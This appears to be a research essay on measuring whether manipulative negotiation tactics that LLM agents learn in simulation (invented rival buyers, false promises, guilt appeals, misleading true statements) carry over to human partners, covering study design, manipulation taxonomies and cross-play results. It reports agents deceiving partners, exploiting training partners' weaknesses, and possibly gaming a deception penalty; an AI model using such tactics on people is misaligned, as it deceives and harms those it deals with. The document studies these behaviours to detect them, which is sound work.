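It is safer to leave the agent unchanged and have another program rewrite only the manipulative sentence. "Someone else is coming to see it at five" could become "I'll be here with the bicycle until five", if that is true. The replacement should be similar to the original in length and tone. Rewriting can also make a message clumsy, so the same program should rewrite an equal number of harmless sentences in the comparison version. Readers who do not know which version they have can then check that the two are equally fluent.

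A model that has just claimed to have a rival buyer may hold out for more because its own claim is now part of the conversation. To separate the effect of the words from this change in pricing, researchers can have another program set the prices without seeing the agent's messages. The pricing rule should stay the same across conditions, but the prices should be free to vary. If the lie makes a person raise their bid and the agent then asks for more, that increase is part of the lie's effect, and forcing identical offers would remove it.

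### How many people it takes

Payoffs vary a lot from one negotiation to the next, so small effects require many people. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference requires 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 9, or about 1,090 people per group. If differences between scenarios explain a quarter of the variance and the analysis adjusts for them, the requirement falls to about 820 per group.

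A much smaller study, with 100 people per group, would usually miss a true gain of 3 points, because an observed difference would have to reach about 6.9 points to be statistically significant. Any significant gain it did find would be more than double the true gain.

The tactic's own effect in the example is only 2 points, so detecting it takes about 2,450 people for each version of the trained agent. The baseline needs another 1,090, which brings the total to about 6,000. Recruiting that many is expensive but possible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000.

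It takes far fewer people to show that the agent's gain shrinks against humans than to show that any of it remains. Simulated negotiations can be run in large enough numbers to measure the 12-point gain against held-out models very precisely, so almost all the uncertainty in the 9-point shortfall comes from the human groups. About 120 people per group would be enough to detect that shortfall. A study of that size could show that much of the agent's advantage is specific to models, but not whether any of it carries over to people.

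Researchers have to test directly whether the gain against people is smaller than the gain against models. A statistically significant gain against models and a non-significant one against people do not show that the two gains differ, because the human result may be imprecise. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the common reasons researchers wrongly think they have found a difference between two effects.

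Testing a difference between differences costs more when all the groups are people. This happens if the baseline agent also invents rival buyers and researchers want to know how much of the gain from training depends on the tactic. They then need both agents with and without it:

(trained with − baseline with) − (trained without − baseline without)

Each of the four averages adds uncertainty, so detecting a difference of the same size takes twice as many people per group as a two-group comparison, or four times as many people overall. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, adds that differences between effects are often smaller than the effects themselves. If the difference is half the size of the effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the effect. If the gain falls from 3 points to 1, the four-group test needs about 4,900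 people per group, or nearly 20,000 in total. A study whose baseline never uses the tactic doesn't need this larger sample.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Given those numbers, a study might run thousands of simulated negotiations and recruit only a few people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine two ways of doing this in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The more common is to check that simulated answers resemble human ones on some tasks, then trust the simulation on similar tasks. Hullman and colleagues argue that this cannot rule out systematic error, even when the simulation is usually right. In a demonstration they cite, model-generated labels were 90% accurate but biased the estimated effect by about 30%.

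This can happen when the errors depend on what is being studied. In the invented table, held-out models give the baseline agent 3 points more than people do but give the trained agent 12 points more, so the simulation exaggerates the gain from training by 9 points. Training makes this pattern likely because it rewards an agent for finding whatever makes simulated partners concede too much.

Statistical calibration instead measures the error and corrects for it. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, call an experiment of this kind a mixed subjects design. The researchers run a large simulation and recruit a smaller group of people. For each person, they also simulate the same negotiation, with the same agent, scenario and personal details. The simplest correction is:

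corrected gain = gain in the large simulation + (gain with people − gain in the matching simulations)

Suppose the gain is 12 points in the large simulation, 2 points with a few hundred people, and 11 points with those people's simulated counterparts. The corrected gain is 12 + (2 − 11) = 3 points. Even if the simulation is badly biased, the bias cancels on average because the simulated counterparts share it.

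The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. If simulated and real payoffs are equally variable and their correlation is below 0.5, the simple formula gives a noisier estimate than the human data alone. A refined version therefore puts less weight on the simulation when it predicts real payoffs poorly. With a very large simulation and a correlation of *r*, this version needs about 1 − *r*² times as many people as the human data alone would need for the same precision.

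The reduction in sample size is modest at realistic correlations. If payoffs were as predictable as the changes of opinion in Shen and colleagues' study (correlations of 0.38 to 0.46), the number of people needed per group would fall from 1,090 to between 860 and 930. Halving it would require a correlation of about 0.7. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions.

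With very small human samples, even the refined version can do worse than the human average alone, because it has to estimate the correlation from those same few people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the refined version does better only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of people. With 20 people, the threshold is 0.24. Using the same people to set the weight and to estimate the average can also make the result look more certain than it is.

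Calibration also fails if the people in the sample differ from those the conclusion is about. Chen's simulator, for example, overstated interest mainly among parents who did not buy. Its average error of about 0.31 therefore applies only at the company's actual purchase rate. If 70% of customers bought, the error would be about 0.18, and subtracting 0.31 would overcorrect.

A correction measured with one agent may be wrong for another. People therefore have to negotiate with every version of the agent in the comparison, including the one without the tactic, and researchers need new human data after further training. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers still need the simulation once they have recruited enough people to estimate its error reliably. Researchers measuring a 3-point gain may not need it.

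Simulations may be more useful for choosing which tactics to test on people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes mapping outcomes with large AI-only experiments and using smaller human samples to find where people differ from the agents. But this screening will miss any tactic that works only on people, so the human test should include some tactics that failed in simulation.

### What each pattern of results permits

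The table assumes that the removed tactic is manipulative, such as a false claim about a rival buyer, and that removing it changed nothing else. "None" means the results rule out a gain large enough to matter.

| Gain against training partner | Gain against held-out models | Gain against people | Gain against people without the tactic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | None | Not needed | The gain is a partner-specific exploit of the training partner. |
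| Large | Large | None | Not needed | The gain is a partner-specific exploit of a weakness that models share. |
| Large | Any | Negative | Still negative | Training made the agent worse with people, and this tactic is not the main reason. |
| Large | Any | Negative | None or positive | The tactic backfires with people. |
| Large | Large | Positive | Unchanged | The agent bargains better or uses another tactic. This one adds nothing with people. |
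| Large | Large | Positive | Smaller | The tactic works on people. It is general manipulation if removing it also lowers the gain against held-out models. |
| Large | None | Positive | Smaller | The tactic works on people, and the held-out models were a poor guide. |
| None | None | Positive | Smaller | The tactic works on people, and tests with simulated partners alone would have missed it. |
| Large | Large | Too uncertain to tell | Too uncertain to tell | The gain is not confined to the training partner. Whether it reaches people remains open. |

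## How are manipulative tactics defined and counted?

Before researchers can remove a tactic from a negotiation, they have to identify it in the same way whether the partner is a model or a person. They need a list of tactics and a method for deciding which messages use them. Both choices affect how manipulative an agent appears, because existing lists differ on what counts as manipulation and every labelling method misses some instances.

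### Lists from negotiation research

Negotiation researchers were drawing up such lists long before language models could bargain. *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998) describes tactics as "unethical" if they violate either standards of truth-telling or the perceived rules of negotiation. Two years later, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model*, asked MBA students on a negotiation course to rate how appropriate they found 30 deceptive tactics. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike, produced five categories:

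- traditional competitive bargaining
- attacking an opponent's network
- misrepresentation
- misuse of information
- false promises

The 16-item Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale measures all five categories of tactics. Each category groups tactics that the same people tend to approve of or reject together, but tactics in the same category may affect the other side in different ways.

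The scale also measures approval of tactics rather than their use. Students' approval of the less ethical tactics had no direct relation to how well they negotiated. Fleck, Volkema and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth or consequences* that the vast majority of earlier studies either used questionnaires about attitudes and intentions or looked only at competitive tactics. The older research therefore provides categories of tactics, but few figures on how often negotiators use them or what they gain.

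In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) adapted the SINS scale for automated negotiators. Their inventory has 17 statements, such as "Agent hides your real bottom line from your opponent". People rate each from 1 (would never authorise) to 7 (would certainly authorise), and the ratings can also serve as instructions to an agent that bargains for them. The statements cover tough bargaining, misrepresentation, withholding information, strategic displays of negative emotion, and friendliness. None covers false promises or attacks on an opponent's network.

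In a study of 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent approved of deception slightly more than those who imagined negotiating themselves (4.17 versus 3.86). In another study, people became more willing to authorise deception after one negotiation with a tough automated opponent, even though that opponent had not deceived them. An agent's lies may come from its owner's instructions as well as its training, so a study of whether tactics learned in simulation work on people should keep the instructions constant.

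Mell and colleagues combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into a single "deception" score because people's answers to questions about the three are correlated (Cronbach's alpha of 0.88). That statistic measures how consistent each person's answers are across the questions, not whether two readers would label a transcript the same way.

The grouping counts an agent that withholds its reservation value as deceptive, but treats one that gives the opponent the impression of caring about their welfare as only building rapport. Most negotiators would consider withholding normal, and participants approved of it far more than of misrepresentation (5.09 against 3.69 in the first study). Feigned affection is closer to manipulation. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (2018) adopts a definition that handles both cases better. It covers any statement, behaviour or omission that intentionally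 misleads the other party, whether about facts or emotions. But it depends on intent, which researchers can only infer from a model's instructions and written reasoning.

### What recent lists group together

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues, which they took from a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning
- making someone doubt their environment
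- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They chose these tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The list suits a chatbot that gives advice on policy or health better than one that bargains. It includes invented deadlines but has no obvious category for a plain lie about the goods, so the count might miss a seller who says a cracked bicycle frame is sound.

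*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of 15 strategies. Some distort information, such as fabrication and faked authority. Others target emotions, such as emotional blackmail and false urgency. A third group consists of strategic moves such as bluffing and "feint and bait". This group includes lowering someone's guard with an apparent concession, which resembles the feigned interest that Lewis and colleagues' agents learned.

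However, the categories overlap, so an invented rival buyer could count as fabrication, false urgency and bluffing at once. Yue and colleagues score every dialogue from 0 to 10 on each strategy and add up the scores, so one lie could raise the total three times. Their 1,000 scenarios are conversations between an assistant and a user seeking advice or support, not negotiations. Two of the 15 strategies, doubling down on a falsehood and denying facts, never appeared in 13,000 dialogues.

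The PUPPET taxonomy by Shen and colleagues describes manipulation by its features instead of listing tactics. The features are how hidden the influence is, which emotional, social or attentional weaknesses it exploits, and how closely it targets the individual. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question. This separation helps in bargaining, because a bluff about a price limit and a lie about a cracked frame are both hidden but not equally bad. The test of hiddenness needs some adjustment, though, because Shen and colleagues are mainly concerned with hidden aims, such as a chatbot secretly promoting a product. A buyer already knows that the seller wants a high price, so the seller usually hides a fact instead.

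Some lists of tactics do not record whether a message is honest. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studies a board game in which players form alliances through private, non-binding messages. It labels eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. The message "I won't attack you" gets the same label whether or not the player plans to attack. Such labels cannot measure manipulation, but they can help check whether a tactic-removal comparison changed anything besides the tactic. For example, removing a lie might also halve the number of compliments.

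Li and colleagues also found that the number of sentences a player sent correlated strongly with their use of every tactic. Raw totals would therefore make an agent look more manipulative with partners who talk longer, so comparisons between models and people should use rates.

### False promises and false claims

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between manipulation that misrepresents what the speaker will do (a false promise) and manipulation that misrepresents how things are (a false claim). They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios, varying whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain or lose by it, and how much its success depended on manipulation.

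The third factor, called difficulty, had the largest effect in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and false-claim task. A model selling a product with known defects, for example, misled buyers more than one selling a good product. In all 18 combinations involving false promises, instructions or incentives had a larger effect than difficulty.

Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in five tasks, registered their predictions, and then tested it on a sixth task, Inbox Triage. In that task, a model sorted 20 emails under a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic. The researchers had classed this task with the false promises, and for all six models difficulty again mattered less than another factor.

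The held-out result is weaker support than it looks. If each of the three factors were equally likely to rank first, a guess that difficulty would not rank first would be right two times in three, and six models doing one task are not six separate tests. When the analysis accounts for the small number of tasks, a gap as large as the one between the two kinds would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.106). The categories are also looser than their names suggest. Burying an email is not a promise, and neither is overstating the value of tokens in the bargaining task, where two copies of a model divide 100 tokens according to how much each reports valuing them. Zaman and colleagues class that overstatement with the promises, although it is a false claim about the present.

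Their comparison of the models is more useful for studies of transfer. The six models' rankings on the five original tasks were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. This may be partly because the debate score measures how far jurors changed their minds (efficacy), while the sales score measures misleading answers (propensity). Rankings of only six models are also noisy. Even so, a strong general tendency to manipulate should have produced a higher average correlation. Researchers should therefore count an agent's tactics in the same task they give to people, rather than rely on its score in another task.

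### Comparing statements with the facts

The simplest way to label a lie is to compare what the agent said with what it knew. Zaman and colleagues did this with fixed rules. In the bargaining task, a declared value more than 10% above the true one counted as manipulation. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program marked each answer as accurate, misleading or false by comparing it with the product's record.

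Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but they need statements in a predictable form. In an ordinary conversation, a reader or a model first has to work out what the agent claimed. The scenario also has to include the facts needed to check the claim. A rule can show that a seller's claim that "someone else is interested" is false if the seller's instructions say "nobody else has asked about the bicycle", but not if they don't mention other buyers.

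This method misses guilt trips and nagging, which may contain no false statements, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A seller who answers a question about the brakes with "I rode it to work every day last month" may be telling the truth while hiding that the brakes are about to fail. The method also has trouble with promises, because nobody can check one until the agent has kept or broken it, unless the scenario specifies what the agent will do.

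### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, looked at the effect on the listener instead. In one of their four tasks, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and the scenario fixes five facts, such as whether it has a garage. A language model estimates which of the five the buyer believes before the conversation and after each of the seller's messages. The score, which they call belief misalignment, is:

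belief misalignment = (errors at the end − errors at the start) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

If a buyer is wrong about one fact at the start and three facts after four messages, the score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. A negative score means the buyer ended up closer to the truth.

Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, and belief misalignment matched their ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. A count of false statements reached 0.61. The two measures can also order tasks differently. Of the four tasks, dividing books, hats and balls had the largest share of false messages and the lowest belief misalignment. Appealing for a charity had the smallest share of false messages and the highest belief misalignment. (Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled their published averages to run from 0 to 1, so a positive average does not by itself mean that listeners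 moved away from the truth.)

A measure of belief can detect misleading true statements, as long as the fact the listener is misled about is on the list. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully mentions many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume there are many bedrooms. But they left connected facts like these out of their experiments because human raters would have struggled to judge them.

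Omissions are harder to measure than the published results suggest. In one dialogue, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and avoids the charity's thin record. A judge model found no deceptive messages, while belief misalignment was 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues say the measure detected the omission, since the donor ends up wrongly believing that the charity has already helped 100 children. By their figures, however, the donor believed this from the start, so this belief added nothing to the score. The score rose because of two other beliefs, one of which was that no kitchen was planned. The donor was estimated to have formed that belief while hearing about the kitchen throughout the conversation, which looks like a mistake by the model that estimated the beliefs. The example also exposes a gap in the formula, which gives no weight to an omission that leaves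 an existing false belief in place.

Researchers can ask human participants what they believe. Asking before the negotiation may put people on their guard, since a buyer who has just estimated the chance of a rival bidder will be suspicious when one appears. It is safer to ask only afterwards and compare people who faced the tactic with people who negotiated with a version of the agent that didn't use it. This comparison also solves the problem with omissions, because the second group's answers show what people would have believed if the agent had told them the omitted information.

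Belief misalignment measures efficacy, so it cannot replace a count of attempts. A lie that nobody believes scores zero, and a sceptical partner makes the same agent look more honest. Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty in training. Compared with a standard chat version of the same model, this cut a seller's misalignment score from 0.49 to 0.11 and its task reward from 0.53 to 0.40. Since the penalty and the final score came from the same kind of estimate, the seller may have learned partly to lower the estimate rather than to deceive less. Only a test with human buyers would show how much of the improvement is real.

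### Asking people or models to label messages

Identifying guilt trips, pressure and misleading emphasis requires judgement, so researchers ask people or an LLM judge to read the messages. Li et al. and Akbulut et al. both checked how well different readers agree. In the table, AC1 and alpha measure agreement, corrected for chance; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected from guessing.

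| Who is compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts with one another | 128 Diplomacy messages | AC1 of 0.68 |
| LLM judges with the experts | The same messages | Moderate on average |
| Crowd workers with the experts | The same messages | Below the threshold for moderate (0.61) |
| LLM judge with experts | Clear examples of the eight cues | 94.8% accuracy |
| LLM judge with two human readers | Difficult examples of the eight cues | 57.3% accuracy |
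| LLM judge with experts | A few of the difficult examples | Alpha of 0.15 |
| Laypeople with experts | A few of the difficult examples | Alpha of −0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are more reliable than crowd workers. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the experts were the researchers themselves and the best-performing prompts included examples the experts had labelled. Without instructions or examples, the models did much worse. Agreement also varied by tactic. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognize, but even the best judge had difficulty with personal thoughts.

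The eight cues are harder to recognize than an apology. Akbulut and colleagues built a validation set of 499 messages from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. Their judge did very well on the clear examples. The difficult examples came mostly from messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so they are harder than ordinary transcripts. The judge's accuracy in normal use therefore probably lies between its accuracy on the clear examples and on the difficult ones. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople. But people seem to disagree about what manipulation looks like in borderline cases. The alpha was 0.15, which is little better than chance, and the sample was small.

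Even a good judge gives misleading rates when a tactic is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If an agent manipulates in 9% of its messages, the judge will flag 12.7% of them (0.90 × 9% + 0.05 × 91%), and more than a third of the flagged messages will be harmless. Akbulut and colleagues reported a rate close to 9% when their model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. Their judge found at least one cue in 8.8% of its messages, compared with 30.3% when it was instructed to manipulate.

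In a transfer study, a judge's errors may also depend on who the partner is. Akbulut and colleagues reported rates only for conversations about public policy, because they had validated the judge only on those. Similarly, a judge validated on negotiations between models must be validated again on negotiations with people. The same study found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behave differently. An agent's propensity in simulation may therefore overstate how often it will manipulate people.

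Yue and colleagues let their judge read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its messages. The reasoning can reveal that a claim is a bluff, but the partner sees only the messages, so the label describes what the model attempted rather than what the partner saw. GPT-4o was both the judge and the simulated user, so any phrasing that unduly influences it as a user may also influence its verdict as a judge.

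### One negotiation under two lists

Suppose a seller wants about $140 for a bicycle but would accept $100. Nobody else has asked about it, the brakes are failing, and the seller moves abroad next week. The table labels six of the seller's statements, first with the eight cues and then with the inventory by Mell and colleagues.

| Seller's statement | Eight cues | Mell and colleagues' inventory |
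|---|---|---|
| "I want $220 for it." | None | Tough bargaining |
| "Someone else is coming for it at five." | False urgency or scarcity | Misrepresentation |
| "I rode it to work every day last month." (True, but in answer to a question about the brakes) | None | Withholding |
| "I've given you my whole morning, and you insult me with $120." | Appeal to guilt | Negative emotion |
| "If anything breaks this year, I'll fix it." | False promise | None |
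| "I can't go below $150." | None | Withholding |

Three of the six statements count as manipulative under the eight cues. Four count as deceptive under the inventory, since its deception score excludes tough bargaining. Only two statements are in both counts. Comparing the statements with the facts gives another total of three: the rival buyer, the promise and the $150 limit.

The reply about the brakes is probably the most harmful of the six, and only the inventory detects it. If researchers used the eight cues to decide what to remove, the agent could keep giving such replies, and researchers would mistake any gain from them for honest skill. But the inventory can also be too broad. It counts the $150 limit as deception, although most negotiators would expect it.

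The totals also depend on the unit of counting. Akbulut and colleagues report the share of messages that contain at least one cue. If the seller had put all six statements into one long message, that share would have been 100% instead of 50%. Models tend to write longer messages than people do, so the unit affects any comparison between a model's tactics and a human negotiator's.

### Gains that no list explains

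All of these lists describe ways people manipulate other people, except the Diplomacy tactics, which do not single out manipulation. None has a category for a move that would fool only a language model. For example, a seller might format its offer like a confirmed order, and a simulated buyer might then treat the price as settled, whereas a person would probably object. A judge using any of these lists would not count the message as manipulative, and the extra profit would look like the result of good bargaining. The overcharging seller in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study may be a real example.

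Researchers can estimate how much of an agent's gain the listed tactics do not explain. In the earlier invented example, training added 20 points against the training partner. Suppose the gain falls to 14 points when a program rewrites every statement that fits the list. The listed tactics then account for 6 points, and the other 14 could come from better bargaining, manipulation that the labels missed, or an exploit that nobody has named.

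Finding tactics that are not on the list requires a separate search of the transcripts. One way is to compare the scenarios in which the trained agent most outperformed the baseline with scenarios in which it did not. Whoever reads the transcripts should work without the list and look at the offers, timing and layout as well as the wording. A language model can suggest differences across thousands of transcripts, but people should read some too, because a model may overlook a trick that works on models.

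With so many possible differences, some will match the agent's success by chance. Researchers should therefore check each suggested feature on transcripts that were not used in the search, then add it to the baseline agent's messages or remove it from the trained agent's to see whether it affects the outcome. They can also change a message's phrasing or layout while keeping its meaning. If the gain disappears, the partner was reacting to the message's form, and the tactic is probably an exploit specific to that partner. If the gain survives, it could still depend on a weakness that only models have, so the tactic needs testing on held-out partners and people.

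## What does testing against held-out partners show?

Testing against held-out partners is the cheapest way to check whether a learned tactic depends on the training partner, because researchers can run thousands of negotiations without recruiting anyone. In two recent studies, trained agents kept at least part of their advantage with most unfamiliar models. But one small seller agent lost its gain with one of its two new buyers, and a buyer agent's gain shrank by between a tenth and almost half, depending on how it is calculated.

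### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play became a standard test in research on cooperation between programs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is a better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can single out.

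Researchers can present these results in a matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each partner. The diagonal shows each agent's score with its training partner, and the other cells show its scores with the other partners. In the lever game, high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere mean that each pair has learned a private convention.

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* to study bargaining between language models. A negotiation matrix also needs a row for a baseline agent, since some partners bargain hard with every agent.

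Partners can be new to an agent in several ways, and the subject of the negotiation can be new too.

| What is new | Example | What a surviving gain makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The training seller, now told to beg or insult | The tactic relied on one manner of speaking |
| Model | A later model from the same developer | The tactic relied on a quirk of one version |
| Model family | A Claude buyer after training with GPT buyers | The tactic relied on a habit of one developer's models |
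| Training method | A simulator trained on human messages instead of a role-playing chatbot | The tactic relied on a habit of role-playing chatbots |
| Subject | A used-car sale after training on other contracts | The agent memorised prices or phrases |

Changing only the partner's persona is the easiest test to run and the weakest, because the same model still accepts or rejects offers. The two training studies below cover every row of the table except training method. All their partners were general-purpose models instructed to play a buyer or a seller.

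### A seller that beat only one of its new buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-5.4-mini played the buyer in 80% of the training negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. The test buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same developer, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if there was no deal.

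At the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the average gain over the untrained seller was 0.001 for the smallest model, then 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078 as size increased. Tripling the rate raised the two smaller sellers' gains to 0.037 and 0.089, while the two larger ones gained about 0.08. Most of the sellers had therefore learned something that worked on buyers they had not trained against. The share of their advantage that carried over is unknown because Tabacof and Joglekar did not run the same test with the training buyers.

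They also trained the smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but lost 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5. Its average gain was 0.050, slightly more than the 0.037 from tripling the rate. The per-buyer scores below follow from each seller's average and the published difference between the two buyers.

| Smallest seller | Average | Against GPT-5.6-Terra | Against Claude Sonnet 5 | Difference |
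|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.051 |
| Standard rate | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 | +0.079 |
| Tripled rate | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 | +0.032 |
| Tenfold rate | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.39 | +0.175 |

The seller trained at the tripled rate improved with both buyers, and slightly more with Claude. So tactics learned against GPT models can also work on other models.

The tenfold seller's transcripts suggest that it was too stubborn. In its failed negotiations, it repeated the same refusal to concede on all twelve of its turns. It reached deals 87.6% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the untrained seller, but got better terms when it did. More than half its messages began with "I appreciate", and about nine in ten contained a stray fragment of computer code. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the GPT buyers in training rewarded stubbornness and that Claude did not. Stubbornness, which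 involves no deception, also lost Lewis and colleagues' agents many deals with people.

The trained seller did better against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, but the untrained seller already did 0.051 better against GPT-5.6-Terra. Subtracting that leaves an excess of 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.089 to 0.160, so the difference between these two buyers is real. With only one test buyer from each family, it could reflect a weakness of the GPT family or something particular to either model. A proper test would use several buyers from each family and train a second seller against Claude models. If the family matters, that seller should show the opposite pattern.

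### Detailed opening offers

The larger sellers did not favour either buyer in this way. For the 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the tripled rate, the difference between the two buyers was only −0.002, so what it learned is more likely to be a general tactic.

Before training, the largest seller named at least one contract term in its opening message in 26% of negotiations. After training, it did so in 99.7%, naming about six terms on average. The next largest seller went from 2.4% to 76.6%. If the buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.75. Bargaining lowered that score by only about 0.13, leaving the sellers well above the 0.53 and 0.54 they had scored before training.

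A full opening proposal is an honest tactic, but its success may still depend on a weakness of models, which tend to settle near the first offer. Tabacof and Joglekar do not claim that the openings caused the gains. The second-smallest seller had the largest gain of all at the tripled rate, yet it opened with terms in only about a fifth of its negotiations. The researchers also point out that they had no scripted seller that names one fixed offer and waits. If such a script scored nearly as well as the trained sellers, most of the sellers' apparent skill would come from the buyers' readiness to accept an early offer.

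Some of the gains came at the buyers' expense. At the standard learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled about 90% of what the two larger sellers gained, so training mostly moved value from buyers to sellers. At triple that rate, the figure was about half, and the rest of the gain came from contracts that were worth more to the two sides combined. The seller's average score alone doesn't distinguish between these two sources of gain.

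The largest seller improved much less on a new subject. Tabacof and Joglekar trained the sellers on eight kinds of business and kept back a ninth, used-car sales, for the evaluation. On car sales, the largest seller gained only 0.008 at the standard rate and 0.006 at the tripled rate, compared with about 0.08 across all nine. Each seller had only 128 car negotiations, so these estimates are rough, but even the upper ends of their intervals (0.037 and 0.040) are well below 0.08. This seller was already good at selling cars before training, with a score of 0.64, so it may have had less room to improve. The smallest seller, trained at the tripled rate, gained 0.059 on cars, so skills can carry over to a new subject.

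### A buyer facing a stronger seller

Liu and colleagues tested their buyer four times on each of 128 products that it had not seen in training. The seller was either the Qwen3 model used in training or a model the buyer had not faced in training, GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high. They also had GPT-5.4 play the buyer for comparison.

| Buyer | Reward, Qwen3 seller | Deals, Qwen3 seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 seller |
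|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

With the stronger seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by about 47% and GPT-5.4's by about 55%. The transfer ratio, which compares gains over a baseline, depends heavily on which baseline is used:

- compared with the untrained buyer: (0.408 + 0.274) ÷ (0.766 − 0.013) ≈ 0.9
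- compared with the GPT-5.4 buyer: (0.408 − 0.182) ÷ (0.766 − 0.402) ≈ 0.62

The ratio of 0.9 is high largely because the untrained buyer often offered more than its budget. It did so in 32.4% of negotiations with GPT-5.4, compared with 10.4% with the Qwen3 seller, scoring −1 each time. Training almost eliminated these overbids. Staying within budget should help with any seller, so this improvement isn't evidence that the buyer's bargaining tactics transfer. If each overbid is scored 0, like a failed deal, the ratio falls to about 0.55.

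The published figures are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues define the "bargained ratio" as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals only. With the GPT-5.4 seller, they report a bargained ratio of 0.408 for the trained buyer, the same as its reward, although a quarter of its negotiations failed. By their definition, that reward and failure rate require a ratio of about 0.54. The two figures also match to four decimal places in their appendix.

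The most likely explanation is that this set of ratios counts failed negotiations as zero. In most rows, subtracting the rate of overbids from the ratio gives the published reward almost exactly. If this explanation is correct, the rewards are right and the transfer ratios above are too. If this set of ratios is right instead, the trained buyer's true reward would be about 0.31, and its transfer ratio relative to GPT-5.4 would be 0.38 instead of 0.62. The published results are not enough to determine which is correct.

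Liu and colleagues infer that the buyer learned transferable strategies instead of exploiting patterns in its training partner. Transfer is well supported, since the buyer earned more than twice GPT-5.4's reward from a seller it had not trained with. But ruling out exploitation goes too far, because some of the buyer's original advantage probably came from the training seller's weaknesses. If the rewards are right, its share of the surplus in completed deals fell from 0.84 with the training seller to about 0.54 with GPT-5.4, and it completed fewer deals, although a tougher seller would reduce any buyer's share.

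It is also unclear which strategy transferred. Liu and colleagues call the last phase of training "advanced persuasion" because the buyer again made lower opening offers without losing deals, but better-timed concessions could produce the same pattern. They did not test the buyer's offers without the persuasive language, so that language may have added little.

Even the plea of poverty in the cologne dialogue may have come from the buyer's instructions. The buyer opened by offering $10 and saying that it was "really tight on budget". Every buyer's instructions include a sample message about an apple, in which the buyer says it is tight on budget and asks for a price of $10. If training only strengthened this line, changing the instructions might remove it.

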